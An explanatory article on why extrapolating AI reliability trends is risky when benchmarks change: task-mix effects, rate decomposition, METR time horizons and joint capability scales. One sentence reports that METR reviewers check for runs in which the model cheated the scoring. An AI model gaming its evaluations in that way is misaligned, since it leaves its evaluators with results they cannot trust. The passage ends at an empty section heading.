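# Pitfalls in extrapolating AI reliability trends from changing benchmarks

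## What a reliability trend measures, and how a change of tasks can move it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs such as repairing software. A reliability trend is a series of benchmark results ordered by date, usually showing a failure rate that falls from one generation of systems to the next. Extrapolating the trend means extending it to systems that nobody has built yet. A hospital deciding which paperwork to hand over to an AI system, for example, could use the extrapolation to estimate how often next year's version will get it wrong.

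The tasks behind such a line usually change over time, though. For several years, the standard test for language models was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, around the time that companies stopped reporting the score. Harder tests replaced it, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which the leading model in April 2026 scored 44.7%. The drop from 90% to 45% is clearly not a collapse in ability, because the two tests have different names. But when tasks change within one test suite, or within a company's log of finished jobs, the name stays the same, so the change looks like a trend.

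### Reliability and the operational profile

To measure a headline success rate, a tester gives the system a set of tasks and scores each output by comparing it with an answer key, running automatic checks on it, or asking a person or another AI model to grade it. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. If 430 of 500 attempts pass, the success rate is 86% and the failure rate is 14%. These rates apply to other tasks only if those tasks resemble the ones tested.

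Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of software reliability engineering, gives their standard definition of reliability, which is the probability that software operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The definition includes the environment because reliability depends partly on how the software is used. Software does not wear out, so an unmodified program keeps the same faults, but Lyu notes that its reliability can drop when people abruptly begin to use it differently.

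John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and his colleagues turned the idea into something testers could use, the operational profile. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines it as the inputs a program receives together with their relative frequencies. Musa later explained in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that its purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that the reliability figures would be realistic too.

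Musa and Ackerman's test procedure follows from the definition. The team states what counts as a failure and what the profile is, draws test cases in proportion to the profile, and keeps testing until the failure rate is low enough at the desired level of confidence. If the cases are drawn strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. Testers often depart from the profile on purpose, skipping near-repeats that are unlikely to expose anything new, and Musa and Ackerman correct for this. In their example project the correction factor was two, so they expected the failure rate in operation to be half the rate in the test.

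A reliability forecast is wrong when it assumes the wrong operational profile, which is how often each of a system's functions is used. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs account of a large industrial system, reports that reliability in the beta test differed from the expected figure and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile.

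An old study by Adams of nine large IBM products, cited in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), shows how much frequency of use matters. About a third of the faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

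Zhao applies the same argument to language models. A benchmark of hard, hand-picked tasks resembles the tests engineers use to find faults, and such a test does not by itself estimate how often those faults will matter in ordinary use. An AI system's reliability is therefore its probability of success on a stated task mix (the kinds of task that arise and the share of each) under stated conditions. The conditions include the tools the system may use, the number of tries it gets and the layout of the prompt. Zhao cites an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompt, not its meaning, and found that the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points.

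### The headline rate as a weighted average

Write $w_i$ for the share of tasks that are of kind $i$, and $s_i$ for the success rate on that kind. The headline rate is

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this average and takes the weights from the operational profile. Every benchmark has weights, even if its makers never chose any. If a test contains four times as many questions on law as on chemistry, law counts four times as much. In the paper's default set-up, the weights follow the sizes of the datasets, so reading comprehension gets 85% of the total and programming 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that these weights stand in for real usage data, which they did not have.

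They also varied the weights deliberately, using two sets of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the easier set and 55.2% on the harder one, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. With the harder set at 10% of tasks, the formula gives GPT-4o 87.3% and Sonnet 89.4%, a gap of about two points. With the harder set at 90%, it gives them 58.8% and 84.6%, a gap of about 26 points. GPT-4o would score higher than Sonnet if the harder set made up less than about 3% of tasks. These mixes are illustrative, and nobody measured how often users ask either kind of question.

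*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports the same effect on a larger scale. The researchers repeatedly drew thousand-question tests from one pool using four sampling methods. The choice of method shifted scores and reversed the ranking of some pairs of models.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a test consists of 80% easy tasks, on which a model succeeds 95% of the time, and 20% hard tasks, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. A year later, a new model succeeds 97% of the time on easy tasks and 60% of the time on hard ones, but the testers have found the old set too easy and changed the mix to 40% easy and 60% hard. The overall rate is now 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 60 = 74.8%. It has fallen by 11.2 percentage points even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

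Demographers see the same problem in death rates. A country can have healthier people at every age and still record more deaths per thousand, because it has more old people. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* describes two remedies. One of them, standardization, applies the same mix to both years. The new model does better on either task mix. On the old mix it would have scored 89.6%, compared with the old model's 86%, and on the new mix it scored 74.8%, compared with the 68% the old model would have scored.

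Decomposition splits the change into parts that add up. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes its aim: to explain the difference between two groups' overall rates by the differences in their specific rates and in their composition. For a benchmark the formula is

$$\Delta R = \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta w_i$$

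where $\Delta$ is the change from one year to the next and a bar marks the average of the two years. The left-hand sum is the part from better or worse performance, and the right-hand sum is the part from the mix. (*Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* has the formula in this form, with groups of births, such as those to mothers of a given age, in place of kinds of task.) For the example it gives:

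| Kind of task | Share | Success rate | Part from performance | Part from mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% → 40% | 95% → 97% | 0.6 × 2 = +1.2 | −0.4 × 96 = −38.4 |
| Hard | 20% → 60% | 50% → 60% | 0.4 × 10 = +4.0 | +0.4 × 55 = +22.0 |
| Total | | | **+5.2** | **−16.4** |

Better performance added 5.2 points and the harder mix took away 16.4, for a net fall of 11.2. Only the totals in the last column mean much, because one kind of task can gain share only if another loses it. The averaging is also a convention. The gain in performance is worth 3.6 points at the old mix and 6.8 at the new one, and 5.2 is the midpoint. Kitagawa also offered a version with a third term, which reports the interaction of the two changes separately instead of dividing it between them.

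A change of mix can also make an unchanged model look more reliable. Suppose the original model still succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, but the mix shifts to 95% easy and 5% hard. This could happen to a service that began with enthusiasts' difficult problems and then gained many users with simple requests. The success rate rises to 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.75%, so the failure rate drops from 14% to 7.25%. The change in mix accounts for all 6.75 points of the drop, since the model's performance on each kind of task is the same. A forecaster who saw failures nearly halve in a year and expected the same again would predict a failure rate of about 3.75%. But the model fails on 5% of easy tasks, so its failure rate would be 5% even if every task were easy.

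Both calculations depend on how the analyst sorts tasks into kinds, and a coarse sorting can hide a change of mix. Suppose the hard tasks in the original test were of two sorts, in equal numbers, with success rates of 70% and 30%, for an average of 50%. If three quarters of next year's hard tasks are of the 70% sort, the success rate on hard tasks rises to 60% with no improvement in the model, and both calculations count the gain as better performance. The rule in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with systems of several cooperating AI agents, is to group tasks so that those in each group are interchangeable in difficulty, using features such as the type of task, the difficulty of the input and the evidence available. Few published benchmark scores come with enough detail for an outsider to do this.

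### Why failures matter more than successes near the top

Raising a success rate from 98% to 99% halves the failures. An office that hands over 10,000 tasks a year then has 100 to put right instead of 200. The same one-point gain from 50% to 51% removes only one failure in fifty. The gap between 98% and 99% widens when a long run of tasks must all succeed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this stricter standard, defining reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For 100 independent tasks, that probability is 13% at a success rate of 98% and 37% at 99%.

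Failure rates are therefore the right thing to plot for strong systems, but they are also more sensitive to the mix of tasks and to chance. In the 80/20 test above, the hard tasks are a fifth of the total but produce 10 of the 14 points of failure, so a small error in their share changes the failure rate a lot. Strong systems also fail so rarely that, on a 500-task benchmark, success rates of 98% and 99% mean ten and five failures, a difference that chance alone could well produce.

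This arithmetic takes the success rate on each kind of task as given, but those rates can themselves be misleading. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together, usually near the top, that it no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Judge drift is a change in scores that comes from the AI model doing the grading, its instructions, or how well it suits newer answers. Zhao points out that a new judge or rubric can alter measured reliability while the service stays the same. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, which can raise its score without making it better at new tasks.

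Researchers disagree about what a forecaster can safely extrapolate despite these problems. Some rely on the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people take to do it, because they think this measure keeps its meaning when longer tasks are added to the test. Lee describes this length as doubling every six or seven months. Others accept that no single benchmark lasts long, but think a statistical model can join many overlapping benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together. A more cautious group regards reliability as separate from average ability, slower to improve, and in need of its own measurements. The most sceptical researchers think forecasters can learn how often a system will fail in real work only from records of that work. In terms of the formula, those who trust task length or a joint scale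 hope to forecast success rates for tasks of any difficulty and fill in the weights afterwards, while the sceptics doubt that a test can supply either the weights or the success rates that go with them.

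## The case for extrapolating: time horizons

Scores on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have no common unit, so a forecaster cannot plot them on one trend line. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, a unit that can stay the same when benchmarks change. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

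This unit lets testers add harder tasks without changing the scale. Once models can do most tasks that take a person under eight hours, METR can add tasks that take 20 or 50 hours. Adding them lowers a model's average success rate, but it should not change its time horizon. This assumes, as the whole argument for extrapolation does, that human time reflects difficulty for the AI in the same way in the new tasks as in the old ones.

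Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. They complained that benchmark makers often choose questions because current models get them wrong, and that these tests saturate ever more quickly. They wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage only tasks of a few words, and o1, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024.

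METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, says longer tasks are harder for AI agents (models that act through software tools) because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this when they sorted failed runs by cause. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, it was 2 of 32, although o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

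The statistical support is stronger. On the paper's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rate, a correlation of magnitude 0.91. The results of any two models had an average correlation of 0.73. (This comparison slightly favors human time, because averaging over many models removes noise.) But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

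### From human times to a horizon

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the rest came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. One is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The other seven were research engineering tasks, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

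METR first timed people on the tasks. It mostly hired professionals with about five years' experience, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The researchers used over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For most tasks, they calculated the human time by multiplying the times of the $n$ successful attempts together and taking the $n$-th root, which gives the geometric mean. Slow attempts affect this mean less than the ordinary one. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on estimates.

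METR next runs each model on every task several times, using a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now makes six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of figures and methods. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. METR then scores each run as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, so partial progress counts as failure.

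METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which reduces the influence of near-duplicates. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family of one.

For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Write $t$ for a task's human time, $h$ for the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve. The predicted chance of success is

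$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\log h - \log t))}$$

When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The fit chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's passes and failures. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other probability:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If $\beta$ is 1, using natural logarithms, the bracket for 80% is $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$. The 80% horizon is then 59 × 0.25, or about 15 minutes, which is the figure Kwa and colleagues report. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. With $\beta$ at 2, the 80% horizon would be 59 × √0.25, or about 30 minutes.

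When $\beta$ is 1, the curve simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. A model with a one-hour horizon would then score 86% on a test of ten-minute tasks and 20% on a test of four-hour tasks. The scores are 66 points apart, but solving for the horizon $h$ gives one hour in both cases, so the method might still work when the tasks change.

By the same formula, a model's failure rate on a given task falls as its horizon grows. On a one-hour task, a model with a one-hour horizon fails 50% of the time. The failure rate is 33% with a two-hour horizon, 20% with four hours, 11% with eight and 6% with sixteen. Once the horizon is much longer than the task, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate. This pattern makes task length attractive for forecasting reliability, but it depends on the curve keeping its shape far from the midpoint, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

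Kwa and colleagues took the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. METR's one change was to base difficulty on how long tasks take humans, instead of on the test takers' own results. Adding a new AI model to the study therefore does not change a task's difficulty rating.

### Why extend the line

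Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models by release date, from 2019 to early 2025, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which assumes a constant doubling time. They estimated the doubling time at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon had almost the same doubling time, 213 days. If the trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

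People who extrapolate time horizons trust the trend's slope more than its height. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time hardly changes. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at the 2025 pace. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human task times were treated and also found that the doubling time changed much less than the horizons.

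The trend also roughly fits older models that were not used to estimate it. METR's first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more, and the estimated doubling time was unstable, with the 2024 models alone suggesting a doubling every three months. The researchers then wrote the 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and its successors. A line fitted only to the newer models and longer tasks, with a doubling time of 191 days, ran close to the older models when extended backwards. This is better evidence than a good fit to points already on the chart, but the trend may still change in the future.

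To see whether tidy tasks explained the result, the researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8% relative to what the task's length predicted. But success rates improved at much the same pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. For tasks under an hour, both rose by about 40 percentage points from 2023 onwards. This evidence is limited because none of the tasks was very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

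METR found that an exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, also builds on METR's trend but allows for a superexponential curve, in which each doubling is faster than the last. One argument for such a curve is that someone who can run a two-month project can probably run a four-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than early ones. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 70 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam,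 2026), which criticises forecasts of this kind, notes that they have AI completing, by 2027, tasks that would take people years.

Early results were well below AI 2027's superexponential line. In the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gave the 80% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader replied that the line showed four hours by the end of that year, nearly ten times as long. But the AI 2027 group was right to allow for faster growth than the seven-month doubling trend.

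### The headline number since March 2025

The 2025 paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The 2024 figure is about twice the three months that Kwa and colleagues estimated from 2024 models. Estimates from a single year rest on a handful of models and can differ widely.

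METR had also begun to run out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). In January, METR had released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with more long tasks. The new suite reduced the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR (2026) warned at the release that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It also had not re-measured the models from before 2023, so nobody could compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period.

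The next model showed that horizons were growing fast and that the suite measured them poorly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on January 14, 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lower end was close to the estimate for Opus 4.5.

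In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. METR (2026) acknowledged that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as the suite saturated. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks. The scale has no upper limit, but METR can measure the best models only if it has enough tasks that they still fail.

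METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The exponential trend continued, although models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), relaying the main figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

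A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about ten times a year, which puts the faster trend ahead by a factor of nine after two years. A 40-hour week is two doublings short of the 167-hour month in the 2025 forecast. At the new pace, models would reach that month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues gave. So far, people who extended the seven-month line have expected too little progress. But the suite, the models and the period have all changed since the seven-month estimate, so the drop to 3.6 months does not by itself measure how much progress sped up.

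### What METR says the number does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. The long tasks METR has in mind are jobs such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

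METR also bases its hours on people who are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, rather than on experienced employees. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on a few real repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours. The AI systems' results on these repairs were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

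METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

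A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of about that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different, even within the suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office that needs the same two-hour job done every day could therefore find that the model always succeeds or always fails.

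## The case for joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR needs a human completion time for every task, and by 2026 it was short of tasks that the best models still failed. Other researchers use published scores instead. There are well over a thousand of these across dozens of benchmarks, and a statistical model can put them all on one scale without human completion times.

The case for joining benchmarks is that each one works only over a short range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. A benchmark separates models only while their scores lie in between, and new models soon outgrow that range. But the ranges of different benchmarks overlap. If some models have taken both an old test and a harder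 new one, testers can work out how much harder the new one is, put both on one scale, and keep using that scale after they retire the old test.

### How scores become a scale

The statistics come from item response theory, which METR also adapted for its time horizons. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's post, treat each whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

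$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

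Nobody can directly observe a model's capability or a test's difficulty and slope, so Ho and colleagues estimate them from the scores. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A low score on a new test could mean a weak model or a hard test, and the model's results on other tests help to show which. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they give WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

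Suppose Model A took only an old test, Model C took only a new one, and Model B took both. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

We assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1. Inverting the S-curve then gives a model's ability relative to the test's difficulty: 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88%, about −1 for 27% and about 1 for 73%. If the old test has a difficulty of 0, A is at 0 and B is at 2. B is one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3, and C is one unit above it, at 4. The best score fell from 88% to 73% when the test changed, but on the joint scale each model is two units better than the last. We can compare A with C only because B took both tests.

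The real data set had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a result. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%. The formula had been fitted to these same scores, and matching them is easier than predicting new ones.

Epoch AI applies the same method to a growing data set and publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, puts no upper limit on the scale, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. New results change the whole fit, so a model's index can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

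### Forecasts and the 2024 speed-up

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They called this forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

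They also tested this kind of forecast on past data. A line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a new high after that date was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose the date because it was the worst one for their method, which makes the small error more impressive, but this is only one test over one year.

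The paper's search for changes in the rate of progress found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the same procedure also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. They tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. On the first three, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.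 On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A hospital forecasting how quickly AI will improve at summarizing patients' notes therefore can't assume that the steeper line applies.

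### A weighted average whose parts change

The company Artificial Analysis also reduces many benchmarks to one number, but its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores. When a test becomes too easy, the company replaces it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these changes, among others:

| Version | Tests removed | Tests added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
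| 4.1 (June) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a hard subset of CritPt v2 |

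Broadly, longer jobs in office software, code repositories and command-line terminals replaced exam questions and short programming puzzles. By version 5.0, no test from January remained in its original form. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they had saturated. When it announced version 4.2, the company said it had held back updates to keep the index stable, but that the best models were now improving too fast to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

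These replacements make the index misleading as a record of progress. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although OpenAI's best model had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The average fell even though the models improved, as in the earlier example of a test with more hard tasks.

Artificial Analysis rescores some older models, which gives an idea of how much each change of tests matters. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lmlearning.cn's copy of the leaderboard, shows Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and GPT-5.5 at 60 on version 4.0 at the end of May 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 in June, it gave the same two models 56 and 55, so the new tests and weights lowered each score by five points. In August, a patch changed the AI models that grade some of the answers, and the company updated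 all its published scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points.

Coverage was much thinner after version 5.0. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) matched 87 models in a gallery of model designs to pages on the company's site, but only 15 of them had a version 5.0 total on November 2. Anyone drawing a long trend from the index would have to mix versions, and Raschka warns that differences between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

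The index still works for its main purpose, comparing current models on current tests. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. Datamager had already built something similar from the company's data. Its one difference from the ECI is that old models keep their scores permanently, and new benchmarks are fitted around them. Adding benchmarks therefore never changes old scores, but the method guarantees this whether or not those scores were right.

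### Too few links between old and new tests

A joint scale depends on models that have taken both old and new tests, and there may be too few of them. In the three-model example, suppose the new test has a slope of 2 instead of 1. Its difficulty then becomes 2.5, half a unit above B, and C is at 3, half a unit above the difficulty. The step from B to C is now half as large as the step from A to B, so progress seems to have slowed. Both slopes fit the four known scores equally well.

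Testers could find out which slope is right by giving A the new test or C the old one. A would score about 5% if the slope is 1 and under 1% if it is 2. C would score 98% or 95%. A few wrong answer keys or lucky guesses could hide differences that small, so models far too weak or too strong for a test make poor links between tests.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI's data with the data behind tests of human ability. A human test may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken fewer than half of the benchmarks. The published uncertainty is correspondingly large for older models. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is nearly as wide as the 20-point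 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a much later model, is only about seven points wide.

Epoch AI creates more links by running many of the same models on its own set of benchmarks, and it has added older tests to widen the range. Ho and colleagues also report that their results stayed very similar when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks per model. This is a good answer for recent models but a weaker one for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which forecasts of future scores depend on. Few models have done well on those benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues say they probably overestimate how difficult the benchmarks are.

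### Uneven skills

A single capability number would be enough only if a better model were better at everything. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A separate Epoch AI analysis of nearly the same data found two main dimensions: general capability and "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

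The defence is that one number still predicts most benchmark scores well, and that researchers can add others where they need them. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on the cybersecurity index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. But every extra dimension needs its own links between tests, and the data are already thin. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a field only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

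### Are the units equal?

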